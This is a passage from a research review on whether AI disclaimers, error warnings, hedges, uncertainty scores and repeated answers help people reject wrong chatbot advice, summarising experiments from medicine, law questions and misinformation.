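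The 2022 data come from only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but disclaimer rates also fell between models from the same company. OpenAI's GPT-4 added a disclaimer to 16.5% of its answers and GPT-4.5 to none. Google's Gemini Flash went from 57.2% in version 1.5 to 2.1% in version 2.0. The early disclaimers also varied by topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 81% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions.

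Models had largely stopped mentioning their own limits, but they still commonly advised people to see a doctor, which Sharma and colleagues did not count as a disclaimer. For *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) sent four models 227 patients' questions about undiagnosed symptoms in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% indicated that the patient should consult a professional. Grok 3 had added no disclaimers in Sharma and colleagues' test, but 89% of its answers here contained explicit or urgent advice to seek care.

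The rates also vary widely with the task. GPT-4o added a disclaimer to 96.9% of its answers about children's hip X-rays in *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), but its November 2024 version added none to its answers about the mammograms that Sharma and colleagues submitted. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports disclaimers in 82.8% of newer models' answers to written questions about back pain, but in 28% of their answers about images.

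Sharma and colleagues want companies to include a disclaimer in every medical answer. That would help only if readers use it to catch errors.

### Learning only that answers can be wrong

The clearest evidence that a warning can make people more careful with wrong answers specifically comes from *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024). ChatGPT wrote a correct answer to each of 54 general questions, then a version with a subtle fabrication and another with an obvious one. Each of 419 US adults read 18 answers, six of each kind, and rated their accuracy from 1 to 5. About half also saw the line "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" with every answer.

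| Average accuracy rating (1–5) | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle fabrications | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obvious fabrications | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered ratings of both kinds of fabrication but not of correct answers, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .008). People who saw the warning also clicked "dislike" more often on fabricated answers. But the effects were small. Even with the warning, people still rated subtle fabrications slightly above the middle of the scale on average, and they were about as likely to "like" or "share" answers as people who saw no warning.

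The fabrications were probably easier to catch than ordinary chatbot errors. ChatGPT had invented them on request, and one of the obvious ones mentioned a secret closely guarded by the world's space agencies. Participants also had to rate each answer's accuracy, which few people do when they use a chatbot.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) measured decisions instead of ratings. In three experiments, people played clinicians and classified images of tissue as positive or negative for a made-up disease, depending on which of two cell colours was more common. An invented AI system, which was not a chatbot, displayed a recommendation above each image. The recommendation was wrong for 10 of the 60 images, all with the same mixture of colours. Afterwards, people classified 25 more images without recommendations.

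In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong", another read that 80% were correct, and a third got no figure. In the other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people, some participants read a general warning that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased or make mistakes. The third experiment also had a group that read the warning but worked without AI from the start.

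| | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on equally difficult images where it was right | Later errors without AI on the mixture it had got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: no figure | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 6% | 28% |
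| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: no AI at any point | 4% | 13% | 6% |

In the first two experiments, as in the invented lesson B, people who read about the risk of error followed much less wrong advice and about as much right advice. Vicente and Matute conclude that stating the risk of error works better than stating the accuracy. Error rates were lower with the risk wording, but the difference between the two wordings could easily be due to chance. The only significant difference between groups was in the second half of the AI-assisted images, where the "20% wrong" group made fewer errors than the group with no figure. Vicente and Matute also mention earlier experiments by Kim and Song, in which people became less likely to accept an AI system's recommendations after reading either wording.

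The general warning worked in the second experiment (p = .005) but had little effect during AI assistance in the third, although the wording and the task were the same. In the two experiments combined, people followed about 24% of the wrong recommendations with the warning and 32% without it. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still helped in the third experiment after the AI was turned off, because the warned group then didn't make significantly more errors than people who had never had AI. This is weak evidence, because the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other.

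In the third experiment, people without AI made about two errors on the first 60 images, compared with nearly four in each of the two groups that had AI. The system was right five times out of six, but it made people less accurate because they were better than it at the images it got wrong.

### Being asked to check

Some warnings include an instruction as well as a statement that errors happen. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson tested one that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and then explained that the chatbot might not know the user's full situation. They randomly assigned 400 people to see advice from GPT-4o in one of four forms. One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice with the warning. A third saw advice with coloured highlighting on the words to which the model had given a low probability. The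 fourth read an argument for an answer without being told the answer, so they had to work it out.

Everyone answered two difficult reasoning questions from the US law school entrance exam, then saw the advice and answered again. About half of the advice was wrong. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Gap | d′ | c |
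|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Highlighted uncertainty | 52% | 38% | 14 points | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 21 points | 0.53 | 0.07 |

All three changes reduced overreliance, but highlighting and unstated answers also seem to have made people follow correct advice less often. With the disclaimer, people followed wrong advice less often and correct advice slightly more often, so their judgement improved without their becoming much more cautious overall. The disclaimer was also the only format in which people gained less confidence from following wrong advice than correct advice.

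This result is encouraging, but it is based on only two questions and roughly 170 answers per group. The disclaimer improved Bo and colleagues' main measure, the ratio of the two switching rates, with a p-value of .04. They did not correct for testing several interventions and outcomes, and a correction could have made that result non-significant. The disclaimer also did not significantly increase the number of correct final answers. People had got only 36% of the questions right unaided, so many who rejected wrong advice kept a wrong answer of their own.

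The same people also estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar from photographs. With the disclaimer, the share who moved more than halfway towards the model's estimate fell from 80% to 74% when the estimate was better than their own, and from 61% to 53% when it was not. This is closer to the invented lesson A, although neither difference was statistically significant. When the model left out the final calculation, the share who moved at all towards a better estimate fell from 91% to 67%, apparently because some people didn't think the advice was worth the effort of doing the calculation themselves.

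Two experiments found no effect from ChatGPT's own warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) describes an experiment in which 186 fourth-year medical students chose between two possible diagnoses in each of three cases. After each choice, they read feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other diagnosis. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

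This trial's results are weaker than its title suggests. Kıyak and colleagues wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so there was no wrong advice for the students to catch. The estimate is also imprecise, and the warning could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. The students rarely followed ChatGPT to begin with, so a warning could do little to make them more cautious. Kıyak and colleagues similarly suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already too low for a warning to reduce it much.

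The warning may have made students think harder. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who had seen the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who hadn't (p = .059). Even if that difference is real, the warning didn't change what students decided.

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, showed people ChatGPT's disclaimer after a misleading article. The disclaimer had no detectable effect on their trust in AI-generated information or on how much the article influenced them. All of the content was misleading, so the disclaimer could have helped only by making people rely on it less.

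### Learning to distrust the source

Spearing and colleagues also tested a much longer warning. In their first experiment, 603 US adults read either a one-sided article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics or an unrelated article about a radio host. Before the economics article, one group read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems can reflect human biases and state things that are false. Psychologists call this kind of advance warning "inoculation". Another group read a passage of similar length praising AI.

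Afterwards, everyone rated how much they trusted AI-generated information and how much they agreed with various statements, for example that lower taxes for companies and high earners would benefit all of society. People who had read the forewarning trusted AI-generated information less, but the article influenced them about as much as it influenced people who had read it without a forewarning (p = .603). The praise changed neither trust nor the article's influence. The article was about equally persuasive whether people thought ChatGPT or a human had written it.

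One possible explanation is that readers became suspicious but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws. Spearing and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 620 people. The new article contained invented evidence, such as a conference paper by a fictitious professor. The forewarning was longer and specifically mentioned fake statistics, quotes and experts. Some people instead read a correction after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and briefly listed common criticisms of trickle-down economics. Others read both the forewarning and the correction.

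| Compared with the article alone | Trust in AI-generated information | Influence of the article |
|---|---|---|
| Forewarning | Lower (p = .007) | No significant change (p = .071) |
| Correction | No significant change | Lower (p = .008) |
| Both | Lower (p < .001) | Lower (p < .001) |

With both the forewarning and the correction, the article's influence was no longer distinguishable from zero. This pattern is a good reason not to treat a fall in trust as evidence that people are resisting errors. But in the second experiment, the estimated effect on influence was 0.25 standard deviations for the forewarning and 0.36 for the correction. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that forewarning is useless.

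Writing a correction, unlike writing a warning, also requires knowing which content is wrong. A chatbot company that knew this could fix the answer instead. Nobody in these experiments read an accurate article on the same subject, so the experiments don't show whether the forewarning would also have made people dismiss good arguments.

Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested a warning about a chatbot's data in *AI talking science*, but only with correct answers. In October 2023, 508 people in Germany read a conversation in which a chatbot correctly answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half had first read that the chatbot's data came from unknown sources and might be of poor quality. The warning did not significantly affect how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. Those who read it rated the chatbot as slightly less objective, but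 the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

This could count as a good result, because the information was correct and the disclaimer did not put people off it. However, the disclaimer may have had no effect because many people did not take it in. More than half of participants (55%) failed a check on whether they had read about the chatbot's data sources, though excluding them did not change the conclusion. People's ratings were much more strongly related to their existing attitudes to chatbots than to the disclaimer.

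### Disclaimers next to medical advice

Only one of these studies, *But it sounded confident*, put disclaimers on both accurate and inaccurate medical advice from a chatbot. Its 115 participants, mostly from Germany, the UK and Switzerland, judged 15 short replies about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. Ten replies were accurate and five were not. Seven of the 15 had a disclaimer, such as a reminder that the advice did not replace a medical opinion.

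The share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% across the replies with a disclaimer, and from 41% to 88% across those without one. The ranges are nearly the same, and the type of problem probably mattered more than the disclaimer.

Disclaimers seem to help much more when the measure is people's judgements of accuracy. On average, 80% of people rated an accurate reply as accurate if it had a disclaimer, and 67% did if it didn't. For inaccurate replies, 11% rated the reply as accurate with a disclaimer and 25% without. Taken at face value, disclaimers raised discernment, the gap between the rates for accurate and inaccurate replies, from 42 percentage points to 69.

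But the design can't support that conclusion. People saw different replies with and without disclaimers, so differences in the advice could explain the whole result. Only one inaccurate reply had a disclaimer. It told someone with heartburn to ignore the problem because "Heartburn is never dangerous", then added that this was no substitute for a professional opinion. Readers may well have rejected it because the advice was careless, regardless of the disclaimer.

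The survey has other weaknesses. Everyone read the replies in the same order, the disclaimers varied in wording, and the researchers classified the replies as accurate or inaccurate without having a clinician check them. People also reported only what they would do about imaginary symptoms. Wanting a second opinion isn't quite the same as spotting an error. Someone sure that a reply is wrong may see no need to ask anyone else, and someone who believes a reply about chest pain may still want to see a doctor urgently.

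### Why were only some warnings selective?

Whether a warning works seems to depend more on what people can check the content against than on whether it tells them to check. Nahar and colleagues' warning had no instruction to check, yet it lowered trust in false content without lowering trust in true content. ChatGPT's disclaimer does include an instruction to check, but it had no effect in two experiments.

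| Warning | Effect on wrong content | Effect on right content | What people could check against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are possible (Nahar and colleagues) | Lower ratings | No change | Often their general knowledge |
| Risk of AI error (Vicente and Matute) | Followed less in two of three experiments | No clear change | The image itself |
| Verify this, reasoning questions (Bo and colleagues) | Followed less | No clear change | The text of the question |
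| Verify this, jar estimates (Bo and colleagues) | Perhaps followed less | Perhaps followed less | Very little, as many beans were hidden |
| Check important info (Kıyak and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | Nothing decisive, as both diagnoses fitted |
| Check important info (Spearing and colleagues) | No change | Not tested | Their knowledge of economics |
| AI is an unreliable source (Spearing and colleagues) | No significant change | Not tested | Their knowledge of economics |
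| Unknown training data (Greussing and colleagues) | Not tested | No clear change | Their knowledge of nanoparticles |

Like a lesson about sampling, a fixed warning can only prompt people to use knowledge or evidence they already have. People who compared the cells in an image or reread a reasoning question could find a specific reason to reject the advice, but people reading about a fictitious professor's research could do little more than be suspicious. This would also explain why the forewarning and the correction worked best together, because the correction supplied some of the missing knowledge.

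This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. None of the experiments gave the same warning both to people who could check the answers and to people who couldn't. The third tissue experiment counts against it, because the warning barely helped even though the images were as easy to check as before.

The tissue experiments may also make the warnings' effect look more selective than it was. People who ignored the AI and trusted their eyes would have rejected nearly all of its wrong recommendations and still agreed with most of the right ones. A warning that simply made people disregard the system would therefore have appeared to improve their judgement. People lose more by ignoring a chatbot when they don't know the answer themselves, as is often true of health questions.

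Warnings may also work better when they are specific. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin reviewed 18 studies in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. They write that descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising, because people then know what to scrutinise. They mention a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which such descriptions helped people detect errors in three tasks. Chiang and Yin's warning about unfamiliar data was similarly specific. The review draws on the trials by Bo, Kıyak and Spearing and their colleagues, so it doesn't add independent evidence about general warnings.

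Blanchard and colleagues also separate three steps that a warning could affect. A person has to suspect that an answer is wrong, check it, and then act on what they find. Most studies measured only the last step, so when a warning fails it is hard to tell why. Participants in Greussing and colleagues' study may not have noticed the warning, while those in Spearing and colleagues' study became suspicious of AI in general but were still persuaded. A more prominent warning might help people like Greussing's participants, but probably not people like Spearing's.

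The experiments gave people little opportunity to check answers elsewhere. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to use outside sources and showed them fixed advice, so they couldn't ask the chatbot a follow-up question. A disclaimer like "Check important info" might work better on a phone, where people can easily look at another source, but they might still not bother. None of these studies tested a warning that the same question can get different answers, or a suggestion to ask again.

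The three tests by Nahar, Bo and Vicente and their colleagues were also short, typically taking between 10 and 16 minutes. Bo and colleagues expect people who see the same disclaimer every day to start ignoring it, as hospital staff do with alarms that are usually false. They suggest showing disclaimers only when errors are more likely. This would also give readers some idea of which answers to doubt, but the system would have to estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong.

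## Does it help to tell people how uncertain an answer is?

An uncertainty cue, such as a hedge or a score, differs from a general lesson or a fixed warning because it varies from answer to answer and suggests which answers are more likely to be wrong. Experiments on these cues have had puzzling results. A hedge that appeared at random reduced overreliance, but a score that roughly tracked a model's errors did not.

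### Turning variation into a cue

Suppose a program asks a chatbot the earlier question about a tablet and milk ten times and gets yes seven times. The program could show the 70% agreement as a score, or add "I'm not sure, but..." whenever agreement falls below a threshold. In a long answer, it could highlight claims that rarely appear when the chatbot is asked the same question again. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing tool, RELIC, that uses agreement between long answers to help people assess individual claims.

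A program can also get an uncertainty cue from the token probabilities of a single answer. If "Yes" had a probability of 60%, the program could highlight the word as 40% uncertain. It can also prompt the model to rate its own confidence, but the rating is more generated text and doesn't measure how much the model's answers vary. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) lists token probabilities, self-reports and agreement between answers (the basis of semantic entropy) as the three main ways to estimate uncertainty.

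In some experiments, researchers write the uncertainty cues and choose which answers get them. These experiments show how people react to a hedge, but not whether a real system would hedge the answers that are more likely to be wrong. None of the main experiments below used a cue based on whether repeated answers to the same question agreed, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of telling users that answers vary.

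### When can a cue improve discernment?

Suppose a hedge lowers acceptance by 20 percentage points wherever it appears. If it appears on 50% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, people accept 10 points fewer wrong answers and 2 points fewer right ones, so discernment rises by 8 points. If it appears on half of all answers at random, both rates fall by 10 points and discernment stays the same, as with the invented lesson A. In general, the gain is

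(u − v) × d

where u and v are the shares of wrong and right answers that carry the hedge, and d is the drop in acceptance.

By this formula, a cue helps only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. But the formula assumes that people react to a hedge the same way whether the answer is right or wrong. Someone who looks up a hedged answer may find out whether it is right, so even a random hedge could improve discernment.

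### Hedges placed at random

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges added at random, with 404 US adults in September 2023. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any sources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers written by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing but attributed to a fictitious search engine. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

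Of the three groups that received AI answers, one saw no hedges. For the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's unclear, but it seems like"). Kim and colleagues picked the hedged answers at random for each participant, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the rest.

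| | No hedge | First-person hedge | Impersonal hedge | No AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the system's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Gave it when it was right (H) | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Gave it when it was wrong (F) | 67.0% | 52.2% | 59.9% | 35.3% |
| Discernment (H − F) | 21.5 points | 38.0 points | 28.8 points | 42.6 points |
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
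| Confidence in the system's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Reported doing their own search | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

The percentages are estimates from separate statistical models, so the rows don't average out exactly. Compared with no hedge, the first-person hedge significantly lowered agreement, confidence in the system and willingness to use it, and raised accuracy (p < .01). The impersonal hedge had no significant effect on any of these. But accuracy did not differ significantly between the two hedges, so these results are weak evidence that the first-person hedge works better.

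The first-person hedge looks like the invented lesson B, because people who saw it followed fewer wrong answers and just as many right ones. But people who saw no AI answers did at least as well as those who saw the hedge. Nearly all of them searched the web, and they gave the wrong answer far less often on the questions that the system got wrong. The hedge restored much of the accuracy that people lost by using the system, but they would probably have been more accurate if they had ignored its answers. Ignoring them would have been a worse strategy if the system had been more accurate.

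Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within each group shows what a hedge did to the answer it was attached to.

| Share who gave the system's answer | Unhedged | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, right answers | 92–93% | 89.2% |
| First-person group, wrong answers | 56.4% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, right answers | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Impersonal group, wrong answers | 67.2% | 52.0% |

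In both groups, a hedge lowered acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. This could be because people checked hedged answers more often. Those in the first-person group reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. But the differences are small, and Kim and colleagues' analysis of right and wrong answers was exploratory.

Most of the first-person hedge's benefit seems to have come from people accepting fewer of the wrong answers that had no hedge. People who saw first-person hedges on some answers accepted 56% of these, while people who never saw a hedge accepted 67%. Seeing some hedges may have made them warier of everything the system wrote, much like the more successful general warnings in the previous section. The impersonal hedge did not have this wider effect.

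Participants generally took the hedges seriously. Of the 186 who saw them, 102 thought the system hedged when it could not answer a particular question, for example because it had found conflicting information. They could not have known that the hedges were random. With longer use, some would presumably have noticed and stopped paying attention to them.

In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025), people also checked sources more often when an answer included a hedge (70% of answers, compared with 30% without one), but only six people took part.

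### Scores, argument maps and highlighted words

Villavicencio and colleagues tested model-generated uncertainty cues. They gave 192 US adults eight yes-or-no medical questions with fixed answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no cue, and a second saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a map of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own score. The fourth saw individual words highlighted in red according to their token probabilities. The scores for whole answers and arguments came from asking the model how uncertain it was.

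| | No cue | Whole-answer score | Argument map | Highlighted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (H) | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Discernment (H − F) | 31.0 points | 21.5 points | 30.1 points | 31.3 points |
| Correct final answers | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

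None of the cues improved accuracy, and the differences in discernment could be due to chance. Highlighting words made people more likely to accept the model's answers overall (p ≤ .05), with similar increases for right and wrong ones. Lesson A had the opposite effect, and highlighting in Bo and colleagues' study also seems to have made people follow both right and wrong advice less. Highlighting may have increased acceptance here because most words in a wrong answer are still highly probable, so a mostly unmarked paragraph can look reassuring.

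The argument map reduced checking. People who saw it clicked a link for 32% of answers, compared with 56% without a cue, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They seem to have treated reading the map as a form of checking, although the map came from the same model as the answer. They checked less even though they were also less confident in their own answers.

The whole-answer score failed even though it was a fairly good guide to which answers were wrong. The displayed uncertainty was 87%, 75%, 55% and 42% for the four wrong answers, and 52%, 21% and 7% for three of the right ones. The answer scored at 87% falsely stated that US regulators had approved the drug dupilumab for sinusitis before asthma. Someone who rejected every answer scoring above 40% would have judged six of these seven correctly, including all four wrong ones, but people who saw the scores accepted 55% of the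 wrong answers.

Participants may not have known how to use the certainty scores. Nobody told them which scores should make them doubt an answer, and one participant complained of not understanding how the system determined its certainty. The scores may have led people to check wrong answers more often, as they reported searching the web for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. But the questions were hard, and people often got them wrong even after checking. Participants also had to have experience with language models and generally held a degree, and many already checked answers without a cue. A score might make more difference to people who rarely check.

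The two experiments suggest that a cue can help even if it doesn't track errors, and can fail to help even if it does. Kim and colleagues' random hedges may have worked by prompting people to look for evidence. The scores carried information about which answers were wrong, but people did not use it well.

### Learning what a score means

People can learn to use a confidence score if they find out afterwards whether the answer was right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people watch moving dots for one second and then judge whether an AI system had correctly named the most common colour. The colours were equally common, so only the system's stated confidence could help them. The system was right half the time, and someone who used its confidence perfectly could have judged 97% of its answers correctly.

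People received feedback after each of 50 judgements. When the confidence scores were roughly accurate, people accepted 72% of right answers in the first ten judgements and 90% in the last ten, while their acceptance of wrong answers fell from 48% to 18%. When the system was overconfident, people initially accepted 62% of its wrong answers, but this fell to 19%. When high confidence meant the system was probably wrong, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern well enough to reach 60% accuracy in the last 20 judgements.

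Even with an excellent cue, people judged only 62% of answers correctly in the first ten trials. Participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' study saw only eight answers and got no feedback. Patients who ask chatbots about their health often never find out whether the advice was right.

Explaining the uncertainty may not replace this experience. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explaining the AI system's uncertainty had no detectable effect on people's confidence in their decisions or on how much they said they relied on the system. *Engaging with AI* (2025), however, reports that people who saw the system's confidence agreed with it more when it was right and relied on it less when it was wrong.

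### Choosing what to check in a long answer

A single score is less useful for a long answer, which can contain many correct statements and a few errors, because it does not show readers which statements to check. In one example from Mei and colleagues, an article written by a language model gives the Kepler telescope's field of view as about 100 square degrees and then equates this with a quarter of the visible sky, an area about 50 times as large.

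Their system, U-Lens, ranks doubtful words, sentences and passages, explains what might be wrong with each, and suggests how to check it. Its ranking relies mainly on token probabilities, adjusted using examples that another AI system had fact-checked on the web. In a separate test, the adjusted scores distinguished factually supported claims from unsupported ones with an AUC of 0.73, or 0.65 for whole sentences.

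Eighteen regular users of language models each checked two long answers about people, historical events or science. They used U-Lens for one answer and a simpler display for the other, which labelled each sentence's support as low, medium or high. They could check five statements in each answer.

| | Simple labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on statements without errors (out of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
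| Checked statements judged correctly | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Time taken | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |

U-Lens clearly helped people choose which statements to check (p < .001). It didn't clearly help them judge those statements, as the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. About 97% of the statements people checked with U-Lens contained an error, so someone who called all of them wrong would have been right about 97% of the time, compared with 65% with the simple labels. Participants using U-Lens did worse than this strategy would have, perhaps partly because they could defer a judgement.

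Both displays showed uncertainty, so we can't tell from the experiment whether either was better than showing no uncertainty. U-Lens also differed from the labels in several ways, and any of them could have produced the benefit. The results still suggest that pointing to a specific claim and a possible error makes it easier to use limited time well.

### Confident errors without a hedge

When chatbots choose their own wording, they don't hedge most of their wrong answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found hedges on 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Hedges therefore appeared more often on errors, as a useful cue should, but they were a weak signal. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, and the AUC was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) mentions an earlier test in which ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged only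 7.5% of its responses.

Hedges this loosely tied to error would do little good. If people reacted to them as Kim and colleagues' participants reacted to impersonal hedges, their acceptance rate would fall by about 4 percentage points for wrong answers and 1 point for right ones. By the break-even rule, they would then judge more answers correctly only if more than about a quarter of the answers were wrong. If hedges appeared on half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, like disagreement between samples in the earlier invented example, they would help if more than about 13% of the answers were wrong.

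Vague questions are a particular problem because the model may have to guess what the user means. In *Wrong with Confidence*, when models answered questions with a missing reference, they were wrong 52% of the time, but only 5.7% of their answers mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption. Someone who asks whether "it" is safe during pregnancy could get a confident answer about the wrong medicine.

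People who get used to hedges may also assume an unhedged answer is safe to rely on. Kim and colleagues' results show no sign of this for wrong answers. People in the impersonal group accepted 67% of the unhedged wrong answers, the same as people who never saw a hedge. But the impersonal group saw hedges on half of the answers in one short session, and false reassurance might take longer to develop.

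Some of Mei and colleagues' participants did describe such an effect. One said that if an unmarked sentence contained an error, "there is no way I would verify that sentence", and another admitted not reading unmarked text very carefully. But 13 of the 18 said U-Lens drew their attention to details they would normally have assumed were correct. Highlighting may therefore expose some errors while making others easier to miss.

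Better models may not solve this problem. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) argues that as models more often admit when they don't know, the errors that remain will mostly be confident ones, which are the hardest to detect from uncertainty. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) calls a wrong answer without a warning marker a silent failure. A company could flag more of these errors by making its chatbot hedge more readily, but the chatbot would then hedge more right answers too. If it hedged nearly every answer, the hedges would be little different from a fixed disclaimer.

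## What happens when people see several answers to the same question?

Readers who see several answers side by side have to find the disagreements and decide what they mean, whereas a score or a hedge sums up the model's uncertainty for them. Few experiments have directly tested the effect of showing several answers, and the two main ones did not use medical questions. In the larger one, people who saw conflicting answers followed the AI system less often, but the drop was about the same whether the system was right or wrong.

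### How repeated answers differ

Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, first looked at what kinds of inconsistency a user might see. In September 2023, they asked ChatGPT 3.5 to answer 20 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular but false answers. They compared three pairs of answers for each question, which they got by repeating the question, rewording it, and following up with "Is it a correct answer?" They found five types of inconsistency in the 60 pairs.

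| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Different main answer | One answer names China as the large country that spends most on international tourism, the other the United States |
| Different amount of detail | Only one answer about raising a chimpanzee as a child adds ethical and practical problems |
| Different details | One answer explains American coffee drinking by morning habits, the other by colonial history |
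| Expanded detail | Both answers say gluten-free products lack nutrients, but only one mentions added sugar and fat |
| Paraphrase | Both answers give the same information in different words |

Paraphrases were the most common type of variation. Only different main answers usually mean that one of the answers is wrong, so a person who asks twice and sees two different texts has in most cases learned nothing about errors. The experiment that followed used only these two types.

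### One, two or three passages

Lee and colleagues asked 252 adults in the US and UK which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The right answer was the United Kingdom, which only about a fifth of people in a pilot study knew. Participants gave their own answer, then read one, two or three passages from a fictitious assistant called Infomigo. Each passage argued for either the United Kingdom or Germany in up to 180 words, and passages with the same answer were paraphrases of each other. Eighteen people saw each of the 14 possible sequences of right and wrong passages. Participants could not search for the answer.

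People who read conflicting passages rated the AI's capacity lower than people whose passages agreed did. One participant complained, "You can't trust it to give you a real answer." Another found the results inconclusive but thought the reasoning seemed sound. Some people gave mistaken explanations for the conflict, such as that the assistant had read conflicting information and become confused. Seeing the variation hadn't taught them that the model's word choices are partly random.

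Average comprehension scores were similar whether or not the passages conflicted. After Lee and colleagues adjusted for other differences, such as how many passages were right and whether a wrong one came first, conflict was associated with higher scores. When they analysed the groups separately, this association was significant for people who read two passages but not for those who read three.

### What the comprehension score measures

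The score was the share of three questions that people answered correctly after reading. The first asked again which country had the most laureates, so anyone who believed a passage about Germany got it wrong. The second asked about a supporting detail that the passages worded differently and tied to their main answer. The third asked about a detail that was the same in every passage, so a careful reader could get it right while still believing the answer was Germany. The score therefore measures both rejecting a wrong claim and remembering a text. People scored higher on the first two questions when the passages conflicted, but not on the third.

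Even the first question is hard to interpret. Passages conflicted when some were right and some wrong, and agreed when all were right or all were wrong. People who read conflicting passages could therefore pick a right one, whereas people who read only wrong passages could not. No statistical adjustment can cleanly separate the effect of conflict from the effect of having a right passage to choose.

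Lee and colleagues suggest that conflict made people read more carefully. Some comments support this, such as "the differences forced me to stop and consider the information". But careful reading and a better selection of passages would both raise the score, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

### Did people reject more wrong answers?

A better test is how often people switched from their own answer to the AI's. Lee and colleagues counted these switches among people whose first answer differed from the answer in all or most of their passages. The figures below combine their groups.

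| | Switched to a right answer | Switched to a wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All passages agreed (one, two or three) | 95% (36 of 38) | 95% (18 of 19) | 0 points |
| Two of three passages agreed | 71% (27 of 38) | 69% (11 of 16) | 2 points |

When nothing contradicted the AI's answer, nearly everyone adopted it. A dissenting passage lowered switching by 24 points when the majority was right and by 26 points when it was wrong, which closely resembles the invented lesson A. In signal detection terms, people became much less credulous (c rose from about −1.6 to −0.5) but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ stayed close to zero). The samples are small, and the true gap in the second row could easily be 25 points in either direction.

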